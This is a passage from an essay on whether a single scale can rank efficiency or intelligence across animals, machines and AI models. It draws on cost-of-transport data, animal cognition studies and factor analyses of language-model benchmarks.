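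Wilson ranked the cyclist first among all moving creatures and machines, but that ranking depends on which ones the chart includes. Schmidt-Nielsen put a horse at about 0.5 calories and an economical cargo ship at little more than a tenth of that, or about a third of the cyclist's figure. His estimate for a cruising dolphin works out at about 0.11, but he assumed that water flowed smoothly over its body, and nobody had measured its oxygen use. Scientific American's *A Classic Graphic Reveals Nature’s Most Efficient Traveler*, which updated the chart in 2025, places cyclists among the most efficient land travellers and roughly in line with the trend for swimmers.

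The chart is best known through Steve Jobs, the co-founder of Apple, who called the computer a bicycle for the mind. Fortune's *Video Steve Jobs in 1980 on PCs as bicycles for the mind* (2011) reports that he was already using the comparison in 1980, and Apple put it in a two-page advertisement in Scientific American. In a later version, which The Marginalian (2011) dates to 1990, he described a study of how efficiently different species move. *Bicycle for the Mind, Steve Jobs* quotes him as saying that the condor used the least energy to move a kilometre and humans came about a third of the way down the list. He said someone at Scientific American then thought to test a man on a bicycle, and the man easily beat the condor.

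Jobs was right about how much a bicycle helps, but his claim about the condor is doubtful. Wilson's text doesn't mention condors. The heaviest birds in Schmidt-Nielsen's review weighed a few hundred grams, while a condor weighs about ten kilograms, so any figure for a condor would have been an extrapolation.

Jobs also left out the words "per gram", so "the least energy to move a kilometre" literally means the energy the whole animal uses. A 30-gram kangaroo rat runs a kilometre on about 0.4 kilocalories. At Wilson's rate, a 70-kilogram cyclist needs about 10.5 kilocalories, or 26 times as much.

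### The same figures in a different order

The runners that Nudds and colleagues list change places in the same way. These five are from their data, converted to calories.

| Animal | Body mass | Calories per gram per km | Kilocalories per km, whole animal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kangaroo rat | 0.03 kg | 13.5 | 0.4 |
| Turkey | 4.3 kg | 2.0 | 8.5 |
| Dog | 14 kg | 1.1 | 15 |
| Red kangaroo | 23 kg | 0.8 | 19 |
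| Human | 69 kg | 1.0 | 66 |

The kangaroo rat is the least efficient per gram but the most efficient per animal. The human is second per gram and last per animal. The kangaroo is more efficient than the human on both measures, so it ranks higher however we weight them. For most other pairs, the ranking depends on which measure we choose.

Across all 13 species in the data, the cost per gram falls roughly as body mass to the power of −0.3. For an animal 1,000 times heavier than another, that gives

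1,000^(−0.3) ≈ 0.126

or about an eighth of the energy per gram. But the heavier animal has 1,000 times as many grams to move, so it uses 1,000 × 0.126, or about 126 times, as much energy per kilometre. Neither figure is its real efficiency. Someone moving a fixed weight of cargo wants to know the energy per gram, while an animal living on the food in a small patch of desert has to find the total.

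The exponent is uncertain. Nudds and colleagues got −0.53 when they fitted a separate line to species below one kilogram, and −0.19 for heavier species, but they had too few species to show that the two slopes differ. The reversal holds for any exponent between 0 and −1, because the heavier animal still uses less energy per gram and more in total.

Even the energy used per gram can be calculated in several ways. Physiologists often plot an animal's energy use against its speed and take the slope, which is the extra energy it needs for each extra kilometre per hour. This works for many runners, but a hopping red kangaroo uses no more energy as it speeds up, so this method gives zero, or even a slightly negative number, for the energy it needs to travel. Nudds and colleagues instead subtracted an estimate of the kangaroo's resting energy use from its total and divided the result by its speed.

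Subtracting the energy an animal would use anyway can also change which of two animals is more efficient. Suppose one animal burns 2 calories per gram per hour before it takes a step, plus 1 for every kilometre per hour of speed, while another burns 5, plus 0.5 for every kilometre per hour. If we count only the extra energy, the second is more efficient at every speed. If we count all of it, the first is more efficient at 4 kilometres per hour, using 1.5 calories per gram per kilometre against 1.75, but the second is more efficient at 10, using 1.0 against 1.2. Schmidt-Nielsen saw no reason to argue about which method was correct, as long as everyone defined their terms. The total determines how far a migrating bird can fly on its fat, but the extra energy is enough for studying how legs work.

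The medium affects efficiency even more. A person needs five to ten times as much energy to swim a kilometre as to run one, and about 30 times as much as Schmidt-Nielsen would expect a fish of the same size to need for the swim. A salmon uses far less energy than a person to move through a river, but it can't travel over land at all.

It is also unclear whether the bicycle should count, a question similar to the one Barack and Jaegle asked about the notebook that helped Notto find the museum. Wilson's figure of 0.15 calories is for a rider and a bicycle on a smooth surface, and it leaves out the energy used to make the bicycle and the road. On soft sand, a walker would overtake the cyclist. Wind matters too, and Wilson calculates that a cyclist riding at 12 miles per hour meets nine times as much air resistance against a 6-mile-per-hour wind as with it. The cyclist's place on the chart therefore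 describes a person using a machine under particular conditions.

### From bodies to minds

A commenter on LessWrong argued that people have built machines that move more freight, further and faster, than any animal can, and that evolution would have needed thousands of years to match them. He reasoned that if technology can outperform biology in this way, machines that design technology should be able to outperform human designers. He was more than 80% confident that people could, in principle, build such machines.

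His opponent replied that this comparison was unfair, and that we should compare how much energy a machine and a bird use to carry the same weight. A rocket flies faster than any bird, but we can't conclude anything about intelligence from its speed. He also thought that evolution was still ahead in other areas, such as bat echolocation and human gait.

The reply is right that "technology beats biology" is incomplete until someone says at what. It requires the same condition that Schmidt-Nielsen did, that the animals compared have equal mass. But it doesn't show that machines would lose a fair comparison. The first commenter's conclusion also didn't depend on technology winning at everything, because it was about one task, designing technology. Even if intelligence can only be measured task by task, a machine could be better than people at that task.

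Chollet compares minds to bodies to argue against a universal scale of intelligence, without denying that people have a general factor. He expects that if many people took physical tests such as a sprint, a marathon, a swim, sit-ups and basketball throws, their results would all correlate. Factor analysis would then find a general factor of physical fitness, just as it finds g in cognitive tests. But this wouldn't mean that a very fit person could handle any physical task, since human bodies can't survive unaided in the deep ocean, on the surface of Venus or in the atmosphere of Jupiter. Chollet argues that human minds are likewise specialised relative to all possible tasks, even though they are broad relative to the tasks people do.

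He gives no data for the correlation, and it would probably depend on who took the tests. Among ordinary adults, those who exercise are likely to do better on nearly every test. But an Olympic marathon runner has the wrong build for putting the shot, so some of the correlations could disappear or turn negative among Olympic athletes.

But the argument doesn't depend on strong correlations. It requires only that a general factor of fitness could exist among people without a universal athletic ability, which is easy to accept. Such a factor would describe how people differ from one another, but we couldn't use it to place a salmon or a gull. Similarly, g describes differences among people and doesn't provide a ranking of all minds. Chollet's comparison makes this distinction clear, but it can't rule out such a ranking, because minds might be more alike than bodies are.

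### Aircraft and running robots

The fair test of birds and machines that the commenter wanted is possible for at least one aircraft. In *Energy efficiency of MacCready Gossamer Albatross*, published by the research group AI Impacts, Fernandez (2020) calculated the efficiency of a pedal-powered aircraft that crossed the English Channel in 1979. He used two measures: distance per unit of energy, which ignores the flyer's mass, and mass times distance per unit of energy, which is the inverse of the cost of transport. The results are ranges because nobody knows exactly how hard the pilot pedalled. Schmidt-Nielsen's figures for the budgerigar can be converted to the same units.

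| | Mass | Metres per kilojoule | Kilogram-metres per joule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gossamer Albatross | 100 kg | 2.0 to 4.6 | 0.2 to 0.46 |
| Budgerigar | 0.035 kg | about 2,300 | about 0.08 |

The budgerigar is at least 500 times as efficient as the aircraft by the first measure, but the aircraft is two and a half to six times as efficient as the budgerigar by the second. Nearly a third of the aircraft's 100 kilograms was the machine itself, so its lead on the second measure shrinks if only the pilot counts as useful weight. The comparison still doesn't hold mass fixed as the commenter wanted, and it hardly could, because no bird that can fly weighs close to 100 kilograms.

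Legged robots allow a closer comparison, since many are about the size of the animals they imitate. Burden, Libby and colleagues (2024), in *Why animals can outrun robots*, compared the two on range, agility and robustness, which they define as maintaining range and agility when the load, the body or the ground changes. They couldn't average their data because they found "no principled weighting" for such different animals and machines, but they could still say that animals were ahead, because animals led on all three measures at every size.

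That dominance depends on which measures are included. A robot called Ranger walked 65 kilometres on one battery charge in 31 hours, at half the cost of transport of a person walking. If cost of transport had been a fourth measure, people would no longer have beaten Ranger at everything. They beat it on range because body fat holds about 50 times as much useful energy per kilogram as Ranger's batteries, and because Ranger needs a smooth track, since even a small stone could trip it. Burden and colleagues also considered only runners with legs, though a car would have beaten every animal over a long distance on a good road.

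Comparing individual parts gives a different result from comparing whole animals and machines. Burden and colleagues compared power supplies, frames, actuators (muscles or motors), sensors and control systems, and found that engineered parts mostly match or beat biological ones. Carbon fibre is three to five times as stiff for its density as bone. Electric motors can turn more than 90% of the energy they receive into movement, while muscle in most animals converts about 30%. Signals take at least 1,000 times as long to travel along nerves as along a network cable. Animals still have a few advantages, such as the energy stored in fat and the number of sensors spread through the body.

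Burden and colleagues conclude that engineers haven't learned to put good parts together. They imagine a runner that combines the best biological and engineered parts, with fat for fuel, carbon-fibre bones and electronic nerves, and suspect that it still wouldn't match an animal's agility or robustness. Nobody has tested this. If they are right, averaging the scores of a robot's separate parts would overrate the robot. Separate scores for a machine's memory and calculating speed might be just as poor a guide to what it can do with both.

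Robots have improved since then, mainly on difficult ground. Frey, Mattamala and colleagues (2026), in *Advances, challenges, and opportunities for legged robots*, report that current machines are reliable on flat ground and increasingly able to cross rough terrain and gaps. Most still respond only to the shape of what they are walking on, whereas a person can see that a stone is loose and step around it. Better terrain handling narrows the gap in robustness that Burden and colleagues described, but it doesn't show that a robot now equals an animal.

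Efficiency has been harder to improve. Some simple walking machines use little or no motor power because their legs swing like pendulums, but according to *ECO* (2026), making more complex two-legged and four-legged robots as efficient remains a challenge. One way to save energy is to add wheels. *X2-N* (2026) describes a humanoid robot that can walk or roll, and it uses less energy rolling than walking at the same speed. Rolling gives it some of the cyclist's advantage, and it can still use its feet to climb stairs.

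Training these robots to handle many conditions also has a drawback. A program practises walking in a simulator, where engineers vary conditions such as friction so that it will cope with surprises in the real world. Frey and colleagues point out that the result is a compromise, tailored neither to the particular robot nor to the ground it will walk on. Newer programs partly overcome this by estimating the conditions as the robot walks and adjusting its steps. A generalist that adapts quickly can therefore make up some of its disadvantage against a specialist.

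### Fixing the conditions

Cost of transport is still a useful measure. If we compare animals that move through the same medium and account for their mass, it reveals patterns that would be hard to guess from looking at them. An eel swims with nearly its whole body and a salmon mostly with its tail, yet their costs of transport are similar. When cost of transport is plotted against mass, flying animals fall close to a single line, from mosquitoes that weigh less than two milligrams to pigeons, although some of the smallest insects use less energy than the line predicts.

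A pattern like this can also cast doubt on a surprising claim. In 1936 the zoologist James Gray calculated that dolphins swim so fast that their muscles would have to be at least seven times as powerful as those of other mammals. Schmidt-Nielsen extended the line for salmon to a 90-kilogram animal and found that a dolphin could cruise at 10 knots on about twice the energy that a person uses per kilogram at rest. Dolphins might therefore be good swimmers with ordinary muscles, and Gray might have been wrong to assume that the water around them was turbulent. Schmidt-Nielsen didn't claim to have settled the question, but having a rule for comparing swimmers of different sizes helped him identify an assumption to check.

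A supporter of a single scale could fairly object, then, that a measurement can be relative to a task and still be objective. How much energy an animal of a certain mass needs to swim a kilometre is a fact about the animal. Many people would be satisfied if intelligence research could offer a few comparisons as solid as that.

The pattern is weaker for animals of similar size. Halsey and White (2019), in *Terrestrial locomotion energy costs vary considerably between species*, cite a study in which body mass accounted for 85% of the variation in the energy animals use to run, but they stress that species of equal mass can still differ several-fold. In their example, a marabou stork uses around eight times as much energy as a turkey to cover the same distance, though both weigh about 4 kilograms. Such differences are easy to miss on a logarithmic chart that runs from mice to horses.

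Halsey and White also tested whether the energy mammals use to run, relative to their size, is linked to how far they travel each day, how large their home ranges are, how varied their diets are, or many other traits. They found no link with any of them. Either these differences in energy use don't matter much in the wild, or an animal's energy use on a treadmill is a poor guide to its energy use elsewhere. If the second explanation is right, the treadmill test lacks construct validity as a measure of the energy animals use to get around, even though its units are exact.

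To compare minds, we would also have to know which conditions to fix. In studies of movement, these are mainly the animal's mass and the medium it moves through. Chollet proposes holding prior knowledge and experience equal when comparing learners. This is a reasonable start, but nobody can measure an animal's experience the way a physiologist measures its mass.

### What running can't produce

An important difference between running and thinking is that running well can help a hare escape from a fox but will never produce a better way to run. People who thought about travelling invented the bicycle, which cut the energy they needed by four fifths.

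Technology used in bicycles also proved useful for other tasks. Wilson describes how ball bearings, light tubular frames and air-filled tyres came into wide use on bicycles and then helped engineers to build cars. The Wright brothers made bicycles before they built aircraft. Improvements that evolve in one species usually can't spread to others like this. Burden and colleagues note that an adaptation that makes a cockroach run better doesn't help a cheetah, whereas engineers can copy an advance from one robot to the next.

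This weakens Chollet's comparison between bodies and minds. To show how far human bodies go beyond what they evolved for, he cites climbing Everest and skydiving. Skydivers need parachutes, and nearly everyone who climbs Everest uses bottled oxygen. Some of the versatility he credits to the body therefore comes from the mind, so the two aren't separate examples of the same pattern.

It also gives supporters of a single scale their best answer to the problem of weights. They can argue that the ability to invent should count for more than the ability to run or play chess, because invention can improve performance at either. This reason doesn't depend on whether someone cares more about speed or chess. Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar argument when they point out that people have dived deeper than whales in machines of their own design.

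However, the bicycle, like the submarine, took more than one inventor. Karl von Drais built a two-wheeler in about 1817 that the rider pushed along with his feet. Pierre and Ernest Michaux put pedals on the front wheel in 1863, Harry Lawson added a chain drive to the rear wheel in 1879, and J. K. Starley introduced a bicycle with roughly the modern shape in 1885. Each had to build a machine and test it. Another commenter in the LessWrong exchange doubted that people would develop technology twice as fast if they could think twice as fast, because building and testing take longer than design. How much an agent can invent depends on its tools and the work of earlier inventors as well as on its intelligence.

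Inventors also specialise. Someone who designs better vehicles may be useless at finding new medicines, so ranking inventors again requires deciding how much weight to give each field, unless one agent is better than the others at inventing in every field.

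## Whether one scale can rank animal species

No other animal has invented anything like a bicycle, so the ability to invent sets humans apart but can't be used to judge whether a pig is more intelligent than a horse. Researchers who compare other animals use mazes, hidden food and puzzles instead. They have asked two questions that are easy to confuse: whether some mice do better than other mice at everything, as g suggests for people, and whether some species do better than other species at everything.

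A yes to one question doesn't imply a yes to the other. Suppose two rats and two pigeons take a test of smell and a test of sight.

| | Smell | Sight |
|---|---|---|
| First rat | 60 | 30 |
| Second rat | 80 | 50 |
| First pigeon | 30 | 60 |
| Second pigeon | 50 | 80 |

In each species, the animal that does better at smell also does better at sight, so a general factor describes the differences among rats and among pigeons. But this doesn't determine which species ranks higher. Every rat beats every pigeon at smell, no rat beats the better pigeon at sight, and the species tie at 55 if smell and sight are weighted equally. Conversely, if all rats were identical, there would be no general factor among them, but they might still beat frogs at everything.

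Differences within a species can also have different causes from differences between species. Sauce and Matzel (2013), in *The causes of variation in learning and behavior*, use scurvy to separate what causes a trait from what causes differences in it. Most mammals make their own vitamin C, but humans can't, because we all carry the same broken gene. Diet therefore explains why one person gets scurvy and another doesn't, while the gene explains why people can get it when most other mammals can't. Likewise, whatever makes one mouse learn faster than another may have nothing to do with what makes apes differ from mice.

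### Differences among mice

In *Individual Differences in the Expression of a “General” Learning Ability in Mice* (2003), Matzel, Han and colleagues gave 56 mice five learning tasks. The mice had to learn which signal came before something frightening, how to avoid something unpleasant, how to keep track of their position in a maze, which odour led to food, and where to find a platform hidden underwater in a pool. A single factor accounted for 38% of the variance in their scores, close to the 40% typical for people.

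For five tasks, 38% of the variance is a modest share, because five unrelated tasks would give 20%, and somewhat more by chance in a small sample. If all the tasks correlated equally, 38% would mean correlations of a little over 0.2, whereas the average correlation in Spearman's table was 0.61. But the result is unlikely to be a fluke, because Kolata and colleagues (2008) also found 38% when they gave the same tasks to 241 mice.

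Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik (2017), in *The evolution of general intelligence*, reviewed studies of this kind in several species.

| Animals | Number | Tasks | Variance due to the general or first factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mice (Matzel and colleagues) | 56 | 5 | 38% |
| Mice (Kolata and colleagues) | 241 | 5 | 38% |
| Mice (Locurto and colleagues) | 60 | 6 | 19% |
| Rhesus macaques | 30 | 6 | 48% |
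| Border collies | 68 | 6 | 17% |
| New Zealand robins | 16 | 6 | 34% |

The figures aren't strictly comparable. The collie figure comes from a different kind of model. Locurto and colleagues concluded that their mice had no general factor, but their analysis included measures of activity and stress. In a later study, they found a general factor only after leaving such measures out.

A bold or athletic mouse might do well at every task without being a better learner. To check, Matzel's laboratory tested another 43 mice on 21 further measures, including running speed, balance, grip strength and fear. The general factor was unrelated to physical ability or to direct measures of fear, but mice that scored high on it explored more. Exploring didn't seem to be the cause, because drugs that reduced anxiety made mice explore more without making them learn better. Burkart and colleagues suggest that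 curious mice may pick up more experience over time.

Evidence from wild animals is weaker. *Cognitive performance is linked to survival in free-living African striped mice* reports no significant correlations between tasks, and a first component that accounted for 20.4% of the variance and mostly reflected how well the mice opened a lid. Burkart and colleagues had already suggested that a general ability could be hidden in animals with different histories, because each may become expert at something different, whereas laboratory mice grow up in nearly identical cages. This is plausible, but researchers could use it to dismiss almost any negative result unless they also show that the animals' histories differed in ways that would hide a general ability.

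### What the factor among individuals might be

Jayden van Horik and Stephen Lea, in a reply to Burkart and colleagues, point out that most of these tasks require an animal to learn by trial and error what leads to a reward. A mouse that is quick to form any association will do well on both odour and maze tasks, so the general factor may simply be that speed. They suggest adding tests in which every animal first learns a rule to the same standard and then gets a single new problem.

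A study of 26 mice partly answers them. Mice with higher general scores were also better at finding an efficient way to search a complex maze and working out what an unfamiliar item meant by ruling out the familiar ones. In other mice, training working memory raised general scores, largely by improving attention. That contrasts with the weak results of such training in people, but the experiment used only 29 mice.

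Rosalind Arden and Brendan Zietsch object that a general factor should appear in most species even if their minds consist entirely of separate, specialised skills. Random damage to a complex system usually makes it work worse. A harmful mutation that affects several skills will therefore tend to lower all of them, and animals with more such mutations will do worse in general. Ruben Arslan and colleagues add that people's test scores correlate with their health and height, which fits this explanation. Shuker, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *General intelligence does not help us understand cognitive evolution*, likewise call general intelligence a statistical abstraction, not a cognitive trait. In the terms used for Anna and Ben, the mouse studies support the summary claim fairly well and the capacity claim much less.

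Researchers disagree about whether a single factor can even summarize chimpanzees' test scores. Hopkins and colleagues (2014) gave 99 chimpanzees 13 tasks and found a general factor, and the results held up when 86 of the animals took the tests again two years later. Herrmann and colleagues (2010) had given 106 chimpanzees 15 tasks from much the same battery and found two factors, one for spatial tasks and one for a mixture of physical and social tasks. Part of the disagreement is about how to describe a set of correlations, which Spearman and Thurstone also disputed. When Hopkins and colleagues described their data in Thurstone's way, the general factor seemed to disappear.

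### Ranking the primates

The best evidence for ranking whole species comes from primates. Deaner, van Schaik and Johnson (2006) combined published experiments on captive animals from 24 groups, mostly single genera, ranging from great apes to prosimians such as lemurs. There were nine kinds of experiment. In some, the animal had to reach around a barrier, pull the right string or use a tool. In others, it had to follow a hidden object, remember where food was, sort objects, pick the odd one out, or learn a rule about which object was rewarded.

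Deaner and colleagues used a statistical model that gave each group a single level of ability, choosing the levels that best fitted the results of all nine kinds of experiment rather than averaging the raw scores. Great apes came out ahead of every other group. Burkart and colleagues report in one place that this single ability factor correctly predicted 85% of the species rankings, and in another that it explained 85% of the variance. These are different quantities, but either would be a close fit.

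The broad order also appears in a very different kind of evidence. Reader, Hager and Laland (2011) collected records of 62 primate species inventing new behaviour, learning from one another, using tools, extracting hidden food and deceiving other animals. One factor accounted for 65% of the variance, and it correlated with the factor Deaner and colleagues found in laboratory experiments.

MacLean and colleagues (2014) compared species on self-control, here the ability to hold back an obvious but wrong response. In their cylinder task, an animal learns to take food from the open end of an opaque tube, then has to do the same with a transparent tube rather than reach straight for the food and hit the wall. In the A-not-B task, it finds food several times in one place, then watches someone hide the food elsewhere, and must not return to the first place. Burkart and colleagues compared a combined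 score from both tasks with the factor from Deaner's study. Across the 11 kinds of primate with data on both, the two correlated at about 0.8, even after allowing for similarities between close relatives. For the A-not-B task alone, the correlation was nearer 0.6.

Three sources of evidence therefore put primates in a similar order. All three are also related to brain size, and Arden and Zietsch argue that a larger or better-connected brain could improve many separate skills at once. A species could then rank high on everything without having more of a single general ability. The ranking would still hold even if this were the explanation for it.

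The order is much less stable among species that are close to one another. Amici and colleagues (2012) found no general factor in the results of 99 animals from seven species, four great apes and three monkeys, on 17 tasks. Most of the variation depended on the species and on whether the task tested memory, self-control, tracking moved objects or understanding how objects support one another. Burkart and colleagues reply that differences in temperament can easily hide small differences in general ability. For example, chimpanzees and orangutans are more inclined than gorillas or bonobos to extract food from things, which helps them on some tasks but not others.

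That reply is reasonable, and it also shows that the size of a general factor depends heavily on which species a study includes. A sample that runs from lemurs to chimpanzees will produce a larger factor than a sample of equal size from a single family. Similarly, body mass closely predicts the energy an animal uses to move each kilogram of its weight a given distance when the animals range from mice to horses, but predicts it poorly among animals of similar weight. An 85% fit across all primates therefore doesn't mean we can rank two kinds of monkey with 85% confidence.

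Adding a new type of task can also separate species that seemed equal. Herrmann and colleagues (2007) gave 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 two-year-old children. On tasks about space, quantity and causes, the children and the chimpanzees did equally well, and both beat the orangutans. On tasks about communicating with others and learning from them, the children beat both ape species. The children therefore rank above the orangutans on either set of tasks, but above the chimpanzees only when social tasks are counted.

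### What a failed test can mean

In 1954 Harold Fink published an unusually ambitious attempt to compare species on a single task. In his Arrow Maze, an animal learned to find food at the end of one alley, and after ten perfect runs in a row the food moved to another alley, until the animal had learned all four. Fink tested 9 pigs, 10 dogs, 10 cats, 10 chickens, 20 rats, 45 turtles and tortoises, a goat and a rabbit. He also tested 50 college students, who traced a version of the maze with a finger while blindfolded. Thomas (1986), in *Vertebrate Intelligence*, gives the overall order, including opossums that another researcher tested later:

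human, opossum, pig, dog, eastern painted turtle, goat, chick, rat, rabbit, cat, other turtles and tortoises

Fink ranked the animals by number of trials, trials with an error and total errors, and the three rankings agreed by about 90%. But consistent rankings may not measure intelligence. A painted turtle outranked a cat, and Thomas gives several reasons not to conclude that the turtle was more intelligent.

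Fink knew that turtles are slow, so he gave them 30 minutes for each run and dogs only 1.3 minutes. But animals learn a connection more easily when the two events are close together in time, and a dog found its reward sooner after choosing an alley than a turtle did. He tried to make all the animals equally hungry by feeding them only during trials, which suits a rat that nibbles all day better than a dog that eats one large meal. He did not try to allow for differences in their senses. Some of the animals were very young, while some of the turtles were old. Every species eventually learned the whole maze, so the ranking shows only how quickly each learned it under conditions that suited some better than others.

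Later experiments confirmed that such conditions can change a ranking. Rats once seemed poor at learning how to learn, which means solving each new problem of the same type faster than the last. But Delius and Delius explain in *Intelligences and Brains* that the rats, which are active at night, had been choosing between visual patterns. They did considerably better when researchers used odours. *Rodent models in neuroscience research* describes a similar case. Mice have more trouble than rats finding a hidden platform in a pool, but wild rats often swim and wild mice avoid water. In a comparable maze on dry land, mice and rats did equally well.

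On one learning test, pigeons rank above dolphins when both use sight, but below them when each uses its better sense, which for dolphins is hearing. An animal learns which of two pictures brings a reward, then does the same with a second pair. From time to time, the experimenter switches which picture is rewarded in each pair, always changing both pairs together. An animal that has grasped this can discover the switch with one pair and immediately choose correctly in the other. Pigeons managed this fairly well. Two bottlenose dolphins learned the picture pairs easily but never carried a switch over from one to the other. When the experimenters used sounds instead, the dolphins did better than the pigeons had done with pictures.

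These are failures of measurement invariance, because the same test measures different things in different species. Because of such failures, the British psychologist Euan Macphail argued that researchers have no good reason to reject the hypothesis that all vertebrates other than humans are equally intelligent until they have ruled out differences in senses, movement and motivation. The history of one test, reversal learning, supports him. An animal gets food for choosing, say, the left-hand panel until it prefers that side, then the food moves to the right, and so on for about 20 reversals. According to Thomas, early results produced a clear ranking. Mammals and birds adjusted faster with each reversal, whether they had to choose by position or by colour. Turtles improved only when choosing by position, and fish didn't improve at all. Ten years later, the ranking no longer held, because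 researchers had seen some improvement in both reptiles and fish on both versions.

Macphail's hypothesis is difficult to refute, since someone can always suggest another hidden handicap. But the more varied the tests, the less likely it is that one handicap explains them all. Burkart and colleagues note that reversal learning is partly protected against his objection. An animal has to learn the first choice before the reward is switched to the other one, which shows that it can see and reach the panels and wants the food. Reversal learning was also the task most closely tied to the general factor in Deaner's data. A defender of Macphail could still reply that many of the nine tasks require an animal to look at objects and handle them, and that lemurs are worse equipped for both than apes.

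Barton and Barrett argue in *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence* that trying to subtract the body is a mistake, because no boundary in the brain separates seeing and moving from thinking. Human babies often fail the A-not-B task, and psychologists used to explain this by saying that babies lacked a stable idea of a hidden object. But a baby that fails can pass if someone attaches weights to its arms at the right moment, or stands it up instead of letting it sit. These changes shouldn't matter if the task measured only the baby's idea of the object.

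If Barton and Barrett are right that there is no pure intellect, then species can't have equal amounts of it, as Macphail's hypothesis holds, and can't be ranked by it either. They may overstate the case, since researchers can separate at least some effects of the senses from learning, as they did with rats and dolphins. But Barton and Barrett's argument still undermines the use of the A-not-B task as a direct measure of self-control in animals whose bodies differ far more than a sitting baby differs from a standing one.

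### A ladder of tasks

Thomas proposes testing what an animal can learn at all, however long it takes, with tasks that form a hierarchy. If an animal succeeds at one level and fails at the next, and both levels use the same objects, movements and rewards, poor eyesight or lack of hunger is unlikely to explain the failure. His eight levels begin with learning to ignore a harmless stimulus and end with learning rules of the form "A if and only if B".

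The fifth level measures how many separate pairs of objects an animal can remember at once. The best results Thomas reports are 6 pairs for a trout, 5 for an iguana, 7 for a large breed of chicken, 8 for a rat, and 20 each for a horse and an elephant. The trout's lead over the iguana doesn't fit the popular idea of a ladder from fish to reptiles to mammals. At the sixth level, an animal has to recognise new examples of a category, and pigeons can do this with photographs of trees and people.

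Thomas's method is better than Fink's, and it needs only an ordinal scale. But Thomas took the upper levels of his hierarchy from the logic of human concepts. The hierarchy has no level for navigating by echoes or remembering where thousands of seeds are buried, so an animal that excels at these does not rank higher for it.

Clark's nutcracker, a relative of the crow, depends on the second of these abilities. It buries pine seeds in thousands of places in autumn and digs them up over the following months. Delius and Delius report that birds that store food this way seem to have an enhanced memory, and that their hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in remembering places, is relatively large. It isn't certain which comes first, because the hippocampus may grow with use. Such a memory also needn't make a bird better at anything else. To find out whether a nutcracker's memory is good in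 general or only for places, researchers have to test it on something it doesn't need for finding seeds, such as colours. If its memory is good only for places, the bird's rank depends on the weight given to spatial memory.

### Keeping the word for one species at a time

One response is to use "intelligence" only for comparisons within a species. This would avoid the circular argument, which people often make, that humans are the most intelligent species because they are the best at what humans do. By that reasoning, ducks could also be ranked first, because they are the best at what ducks do, including catching food underwater with a beak. Members of one species also have similar bodies and senses, so a test is more likely to measure the same thing in all of them.

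Differences in motivation can mislead us when we compare animals within a species, as well as between species. Female marmosets and tamarins have beaten males at solving problems, but according to Burkart and colleagues, the females are keener on food and the males spend more time watching for danger. The difference in performance disappeared when researchers took into account whether the males were paying attention.

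The restriction would also leave us without a word for differences that seem real. Great apes outperform prosimians on many kinds of problem, and it would be odd to refuse to call that a difference in intelligence because nobody can rank a pigeon against a dolphin. Thomas admits that nobody can refute the view that each species has its own kind of intelligence, suited to its way of life. But he warns that anyone who holds this view without compromise may as well call a cockroach as intelligent as a human.

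A more moderate rule would allow comparisons between species whenever researchers name the tasks and have tried to adapt them to each animal. Much of the field already works this way. Delius and Delius report that researchers have largely given up looking for a universal test of animal intelligence and study a wider range of tasks instead. The results support a rough order among primates, at least from prosimians to great apes, but not a single ranking of all species.

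## Whether AI systems differ along one dimension

Researchers can study AI systems much as Spearman studied schoolboys. They collect many systems' scores on many benchmarks and check whether the systems that do well on one also do well on the others. A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with a scoring rule. Most of the systems studied this way are language models, or models for short, which learn from huge amounts of text by predicting what comes next.

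Ilić and Gignac (2024) correlated the scores of 591 models on 12 tests. Zhu (2026) reports in *One Capability or Many?* that the average correlation was 0.73, compared with 0.61 in Spearman's table. One factor accounted for about 66% of the variance. Ilić and Gignac still preferred the term "achievement" to "intelligence". According to Krakauer, they found signs of acquired knowledge but little evidence of fluid intelligence. Burnell and colleagues (2023) had already found three factors in a study of 29 models and 27 tasks, so the number of dimensions was in dispute from the start.

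### A general component that may be shrinking

Krakauer collected published scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025. Only 19 had scores on all five of his main benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. The first component accounted for 90% of the variance, compared with the usual 40 to 60% in human test batteries.

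The weakest of the 19 models was a version of Llama 2 from July 2023, and one of the two strongest was OpenAI's o1-preview from September 2024, which scored far higher on all five benchmarks. Such a wide range produces a large general factor, as it does in samples that run from lemurs to chimpanzees, so the size of the factor doesn't mean that models are more general than people.

Krakauer removed the effect of progress by fitting a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and keeping only each model's distance above or below the line. A model then counts as good at mathematics only if it scored above the trend for its release date. The first component still accounted for 77% of the variance, so models that were above the trend on one benchmark tended to be above it on the others.

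He also analysed four of the benchmarks, leaving out science, separately for each period.

| Release period | Models | Share of the first component |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

Krakauer's explanation is that companies first built ever larger versions of the same design, which improved at everything together, and later began to specialise. For example, some of the newest models in his data write out long chains of reasoning before they answer.

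The 64% is weak evidence for this. If we gave four models random scores on four benchmarks, the first component would account for about 60% of the variance on average, because a few points are easy to fit. Krakauer accepts that four models are too few for a statistical test and treats the result for the last period as descriptive. Wherever he could run the test, he found no second component larger than chance would produce.

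The five-benchmark version is a little better. The share fell from 92% to 77% between the second and third periods, with seven models in each. Both shares are well above chance, but Krakauer tested each against random scores, not against the other, and with so few models the drop could easily be due to luck. The general component may have weakened as companies specialised, but these data can't establish that.

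He also looked for specialisation by subtracting the general component from each model's scores and correlating the remainders. Seven of the ten correlations were negative, and the average was −0.24, which he took as a sign that models gain some abilities at the expense of others. However, the subtraction itself produces negative correlations. The five benchmarks count almost equally in the component, so a model's five remainders must add up to about zero, and if one is positive, others must be negative. If the remainders vary by similar amounts, the ten correlations will average about −0.25 whatever the models are like.

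The differences between the pairs are more informative. After the subtraction, competition mathematics still correlated 0.59 with science, and school arithmetic correlated 0.53 with programming. This might reflect two narrower abilities beneath the general one, but the pattern comes from only 19 models.

### Why researchers count one factor, or five, or eight

Zhu had newer and more complete data from a leaderboard run by the company Artificial Analysis, which tests the models itself. On 6 July 2026 the leaderboard listed 548 configurations, each a model at a particular setting, such as how much it reasons before answering. Zhu chose twelve benchmarks, and 96 of the configurations had scores on all of them. Scores on every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.79.

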